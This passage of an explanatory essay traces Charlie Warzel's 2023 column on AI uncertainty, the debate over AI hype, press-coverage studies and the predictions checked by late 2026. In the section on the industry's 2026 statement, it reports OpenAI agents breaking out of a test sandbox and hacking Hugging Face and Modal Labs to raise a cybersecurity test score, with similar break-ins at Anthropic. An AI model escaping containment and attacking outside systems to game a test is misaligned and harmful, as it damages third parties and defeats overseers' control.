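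Merchant considered the alarm harmful as well as self-serving, because it obscured more immediate problems, including biased results, misinformation, the use of artists' work without permission, and falling pay for copywriters and coders. He also quoted Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrot" paper, as saying that one of the biggest harms of LLMs came from claiming that they had "human-competitive intelligence". One of his examples was a tweet by US senator Chris Murphy claiming that ChatGPT "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". Merchant wrote that it had not.

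Others made parts of the same argument. Emily Bender, whose research the pause letter cited, said the letter misrepresented her work and was "dripping with #Aihype". The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said the letter made real harms harder to tackle. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* later summarized Merchant's argument as "The paranoia is the marketing." *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public weighs such risks, cites a similar complaint from the editors of Nature, who called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive.

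Merchant was right that OpenAI stood to gain from looking powerful, but a statement can be good marketing and also true, and his argument doesn't help us tell which fears are justified. It also explains some people's behaviour better than others'. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, had a different interest: Columbia Journalism Review noted reports that he was gathering servers to build a language model at Twitter, so a pause might have helped him catch up. OpenAI had removed Labenz from the red team after he took his worries to a board member. A company that only wanted people to be afraid would have had little reason to do that, although it might still have wanted to control who raised the alarm.

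Part of the criticism applies to Warzel. He complained about hype and then ended with a comparison to the atomic bomb, which makes the product seem enormous however heavily he qualifies it. The comparison was also more ordinary than he may have realised. *Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester paper, found that comparisons with nuclear weapons or climate impacts were common in all three newspapers it studied. It nevertheless warns against dismissing such coverage as mere hype, and argues that journalists become actors in the stories they tell about AI, which certainly fits Roose.

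The complaint about insiders applies less well, because Warzel challenged Altman and Schmidt instead of just repeating their opinions. His main claim would also make a poor advertisement, because a company choosing office software wants to hear that the seller can predict what the software will do.

Warzel did mention present harms, such as lost call-centre jobs, but a reader is much more likely to remember Los Alamos.

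### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of existential risk from AI distracts people from its present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all, for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first and third recruited Americans, and the second was split equally between Americans and Britons.

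They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines about AI in the style of the New York Times, so that the items would differ in content but not in style. One group saw five items about existential threats, another saw five about immediate harms, and a third saw five about benefits. A control group saw none. Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI. By the third experiment, participants separately rated whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

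The existential headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. On a five-point scale, participants' rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, participants' rating of AI's capacity to cause those harms also rose, by 0.18 points.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines thought that immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple tests, this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against a cut-off of 0.05). The larger third experiment found no such drop. In every group in that experiment, including the one that had just read about existential threats, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms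 than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that readers who start to worry about extinction stop worrying about bias or jobs. But reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from reading months of coverage, and Merchant and the others also worried about where governments and funders would focus. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the same reservation. Critics writing in Scientific American accused AI companies of research reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

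Governments took up both present harms and existential risk in 2023. In the weeks after the pause letter, Italian officials banned ChatGPT over alleged privacy violations, and the Biden administration began to examine whether AI tools needed regulation because people might use them to discriminate or spread harmful information. Later in the year, existential risk also reached the agenda in the White House and 10 Downing Street.

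### What the rest of the press was printing

Merchant wrote that AI doomsaying was "absolutely everywhere". Researchers who tallied the press coverage found a lot of alarm, but most of it had little to do with extinction.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles that 18 popular news sites published in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it. The researchers used software to label the kind of situation each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a risk. After the release, the share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became three times as common relative to everything else.

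Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger or a defence against it. One found that AI was the source in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other found 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud and cheating in exams, though mentions of vague threats from AI also roughly doubled. Only about 1.9% of articles mentioned AGI, and that share hardly changed. References to executives, politicians and other leaders became noticeably more common, which gives some support to the critics' complaint about insiders.

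British headlines were similar. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, sorted 671 of them from January to May 2023 by theme. They classed 37% as "impending danger", 26% as explanation and 13% as positive uses. But the danger category was broad, including both Musk's talk of "annihilation" and a Daily Mail headline about robots putting a quarter of jobs at risk.

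A larger study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), used an LLM to extract the negative effects of AI described in news articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of its six categories, risks to society came first and existential risks came fifth, ahead of environmental risks.

American and Canadian journalists did not single AI out for negative coverage either. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two LLMs to judge the tone of articles from 12 English-language news organisations. They estimated that a North American article about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, more than twice the figure for China, India or the Middle East. But the chance was higher, at 40.8%, for North American articles that came up in the same search and were mainly about something else.

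The counts suggest that a reader of ordinary news in early 2023 was more likely to see AI described as a threat to jobs or exams than as a successor to the atomic bomb. They don't measure essays like Warzel's, though, because Ryazanov and colleagues left out sites that required a subscription, including the New York Times, and Roe and Perkins looked only at British headlines.

### How people received the column

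Few people seem to have answered Warzel in print. Merchant's examples of doomsaying included the Harari essay, the pause letter and Roose's conversation with Bing, but he left Warzel out. Mathew Ingram also left him out when he surveyed the debate for the Columbia Journalism Review in April.

The clearest response came from Derek Thompson, a colleague at The Atlantic, who invited Warzel to appear on his podcast Plain English on 21 March. He introduced Warzel as "a bard of uncertainty". Warzel was more practical and more openly enthusiastic in conversation than in the column. He and Thompson were paying $20 a month to experiment with GPT-4, while some Bing users might not know they were using it. As in the column, he expected office workers to encounter GPT-4 in their employers' software, much as they had encountered autocorrect in Gmail.

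Warzel's favourite example was someone who gave GPT-4 a budget of $100 and asked it to build a business that made as much money as possible without breaking the law. They settled on environmentally friendly products, and GPT-4 was helping with the website and logo. Warzel said people were used to asking a computer for one answer and would have to learn to give it problems with several steps, such as working out whether an IKEA bed would fit in the back of a Ford Fiesta. He said the software would make a lot of inferences, "right or wrong", along the way.

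## Which predictions came true, and how did Warzel's view change?

Warzel made few predictions and hedged them, saying some might happen in "the next few months". Six of his expectations are specific enough to check.

| What Warzel expected | In 2023 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots replace call-centre workers | A few cases | Partly true |
| Copyright lawsuits | True | True |
| Deepfakes | True | True |
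| Generative AI inside office software | True, on a small scale | True |
| Workers become "middle managers of AI tools" | Not yet | True of many programmers |
| Computing costs so large that their financing is unclear | True | Companies found the money, but returns are in doubt |

Lawsuits were the safest prediction, because Getty Images and a group of artists had already sued the makers of image generators before the column came out. In July 2023, the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued OpenAI and Meta, and in December the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

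The first famous deepfakes appeared four days after the column. On 20 March 2023 Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, posted AI-generated pictures of police arresting Donald Trump, and millions of people saw them. The problem was much worse by January 2026, when The Atlantic's *Galaxy Brain*, the podcast Warzel has hosted since November 2025, ran two episodes on people using Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to make and spread sexualised images, often of women, without their consent.

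Microsoft announced an AI assistant for Word, Excel and Outlook on the day the column appeared, so AI in office software was hardly a prediction.

Warzel's prediction about call centres is harder to judge. In July 2023 the head of Dukaan, an Indian e-commerce company, said he had replaced 90% of his support staff with a chatbot, so the prediction came true for at least one company within Warzel's time frame. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its assistant did the work of 700 agents, but a year later it was hiring people again because the quality of service had suffered. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, though Salesforce sells this kind of software, so he had a reason to publicise the cut. Companies have replaced some workers, but these cases don't show how many jobs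 the industry as a whole has lost.

"Middle managers of AI tools" described few people's jobs in 2023, but it describes a lot of programming now. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later undid did not rise. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Somebody still has to decide what to build and check that it works, and that work presumably takes up more of the day when the code comes quickly.

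OpenAI's researchers also work this way. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. An agent that fails half the time needs a supervisor, though the supervisor's job may change again soon at this rate of improvement. Warzel returned to the idea in April 2026 with an episode called "Is AI Going to Turn Us All Into Middle Managers?" The Atlantic's description of the episode mentions a gap between the hype and what was happening in offices.

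The column cited a cost of $4 billion for Bing's chatbot. In February 2026 the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) put the investment announced by the four big platform companies at $650 billion, about 160 times as much, although that pays for far more than one chatbot. Warzel had asked who would pay. The money has come from the companies' older businesses, lenders and investors. Anthropic sold shares to the public in the autumn of 2026 and is now one of the largest companies in the world, according to WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash*. Evans also noted widespread worry that the investment would not pay off.

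### Herbert Simon and the opposite mistake

Warzel cited a prediction by Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, as a warning against overconfidence. In the 1960s Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but by the 1980s they could do very little of it.

Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The public missed by the most, along with superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting other events. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Todd expected faster progress than most, but even he had predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

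Company leaders were the exception and had been slightly too optimistic. Simon built AI systems himself, so his example is still a fair warning about builders, but it is less useful for deciding how much the rest of us should expect. Todd's scoring also covers only a year and a half of very fast progress, and someone who did well over that period could still be as wrong as Simon about the next twenty years.

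Warzel's radical uncertainty held up better than most of these forecasts. He later moved away from it.

### What Warzel wrote next

In the column, Warzel could only quote Altman from a blog post. In 2024 he interviewed Altman and Arianna Huffington about Thrive AI Health, their new company, which planned to build an AI health coach. In the resulting article, *AI Has Become a Technology of Faith*, he argued that most talk of AI's greatest capabilities was a sales pitch based on "a vision of a theoretical future." He added that AI leaders were not necessarily lying or ignorant of their subject, but wrote that in the grandest conversations about AI, "most of the time, everyone is making things up."

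Warzel's complaint had changed since 2023, when he said that the builders could not explain their own work. He now objected that they wanted the public to trust them about things that did not exist yet.

In *AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event*, published on 18 August, Warzel (2025) described watching the former CNN anchor Jim Acosta interview an AI version of Joaquin Oliver, a teenager killed in the Parkland school shooting. Oliver's parents had helped create it to campaign for gun control. Warzel was disgusted with Acosta but felt unable to judge the parents. He called this mixture of "shock, confusion, and ambivalence" the defining emotion of the generative-AI era. In 2023 he had mostly described his own disorientation, but by 2025 he thought nearly everyone shared it.

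He also now suggested that the models might be just "good enough", useful to many people without being revolutionary. He wrote that they did not think, and that there was little compelling evidence they would evolve "without some kind of quantum research leap". OpenAI had released GPT-5 that month to mixed reviews. Altman had promised PhD-level intelligence, but early users caught the model making simple arithmetic errors. Warzel feared that people would pollute the internet, reorganise the economy and hand over much of their thinking for a technology that never came close to what was promised. He had written in 2023 that he did not lie awake worrying about murderous machines, but he now wrote that "good enough" was keeping him up at night.

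AI sceptics welcomed the headline. *"AI" skepticism went mainstream this week* (2025), a newsletter from Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the podcast Emily Bender co-hosts, listed it among signs that opinion might be turning against AI. The essay itself was less dismissive. Warzel granted that AI tools had transformed the economy and the internet, and that by most accounts they were helpful for coding.

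Coding also caused the industry's next alarm. In February 2026 a blog post went viral in which a San Francisco developer argued that everything had changed since the previous autumn. Evans recommended it for its psychology rather than its argument. On 20 February Warzel released "The AI-Panic Cycle—And What's Actually Different Now", an episode with the technologist Anil Dash as guest. In its description of the episode, The Atlantic acknowledges that coding agents that could work in the background like personal assistants were new, but also blames hype and venture capital for distorting the conversation. Dash (2026), in *Talking through the tech reckoning*, described the starting topic as "alarmist hype".

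In June Warzel spoke to the writer Cory Doctorow for The Atlantic's *How to Think About AI Before It's Too Late*. Doctorow argued that what a gadget does matters less than who it does it for and who it does it to. As a podcast host, Warzel doesn't have to agree with his guests, but his choice of them suggests he had become more interested in who benefits from AI than in what it is.

### The missing research leap

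Mathematics is a good test of the 2025 essay because people can check a proof without trusting the company that produced it. Some evidence against the essay already existed when Warzel wrote it. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Those contest problems had known solutions, but in 2026 AI solved problems that nobody had solved before.

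The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described several of them in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a question about the limits of computation that had been open since 2002. Many practical problems, such as dividing a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them, are too hard to solve perfectly, so programmers settle for approximate answers. The conjecture implies that for many such problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation is NP-hard. Roughly, this means a fast method would also give fast solutions to a huge family of problems that researchers believe have none. OpenAI also released a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks each step. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contained a completely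 new construction.

In November mathematicians also used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. AI did more than find counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by searching very fast. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

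Warzel had asked what would happen if the models never developed the kind of creative ingenuity that powers human intelligence. In mathematics, they developed it within about fourteen months. The models also got much better, though he had mentioned the research leap as a reason to doubt that they would. In his defense, the leap may have taken place inside laboratories that keep their methods secret.

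His worry about "good enough" models has held up better than the forecast, because most of the harms he listed do not depend on the models being mediocre. People can rely on a model for too much of their thinking even when it is excellent.

### The builders sign their names

In 2023, Warzel relied on one anonymous employee to describe the fear inside AI companies. By the summer of 2026, more than a thousand people in the industry were willing to sign a public statement.

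The statement followed an incident that OpenAI revealed on 21 July. Its agents had broken out of a closed test environment, got onto the internet, and hacked Hugging Face, Modal Labs and perhaps other companies to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt. Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins by its own models at about the same time.

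In *Pacing the Frontier*, released on 28 July 2026, the signatories warned of a real risk that AI development would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for pacing AI development. This request was milder than the 2023 pause letter's because it did not ask anyone to stop. As Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary.

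The early list had 1,171 names, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026). That is still a small part of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi, 2026) reproduced a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's. The share was much higher among the best-known researchers. We can't tell how many of the employees who didn't sign disagreed with the letter and how many never got round to signing it.

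Some signatories added comments that would have fitted into Warzel's column. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years at Google testing what AI could do, called the recent pace of progress "a shock". Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that builds better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction", and Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom. None of Warzel's interviewees had mentioned nuclear weapons in 2023.

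### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Newton (2026) put the post's views at 159 million within days in *The AI safety vibe shift*. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon did not respond to requests for comment.

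Coxon also tried to explain why people would build something they feared. In passages quoted by CTech, an Israeli technology site, he wrote that many at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood them but were locked in a race. He said that executives and senior researchers expressed more fear in private than in public, much as Warzel's anonymous source had suggested.

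Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him publicly. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. His statement is stronger evidence of what insiders believe than Coxon's post, because he was speaking under his own name and against his employer's commercial interest. But Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, notes that Hubinger had been saying such things since at least 2022.

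Warzel thought the builders did not know what they were building, whereas Coxon was quite sure they were building superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and thought they had no safe way to do it.

The size of his audience doesn't show that he was right. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and suggests that public anger about data centres had prepared people to listen. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people repeat it, whether or not it is true.

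Some critics thought the warning was useless. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had left people anxious without telling them what to do.

Cal Newport, who had called ChatGPT "more automaton than golem" in 2023, argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that many key innovations would have to come first. He still wanted outsiders to intervene, because he thought the belief in superintelligence made the companies reckless. He compared the test that led to the Hugging Face attack to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the motorway and hoping one would avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. His point about recklessness holds whether or not superintelligence is possible, but his confidence about the missing innovations is harder to share, since Warzel had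 made much the same argument a year earlier and OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture a month after Newport wrote.

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, was suspicious that Altman, Amodei and Musk had all called for a slowdown within days of Coxon's post, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She argued that talk of extinction let them avoid those subjects, whether or not they were sincere. But AI stocks had fallen during the alarm, as she acknowledged, so the warnings would have been a poor way to attract investors. If Lichtenberg is right about the data centres, people listened to Coxon partly because they were already angry about the harms Lennard wanted them to notice.
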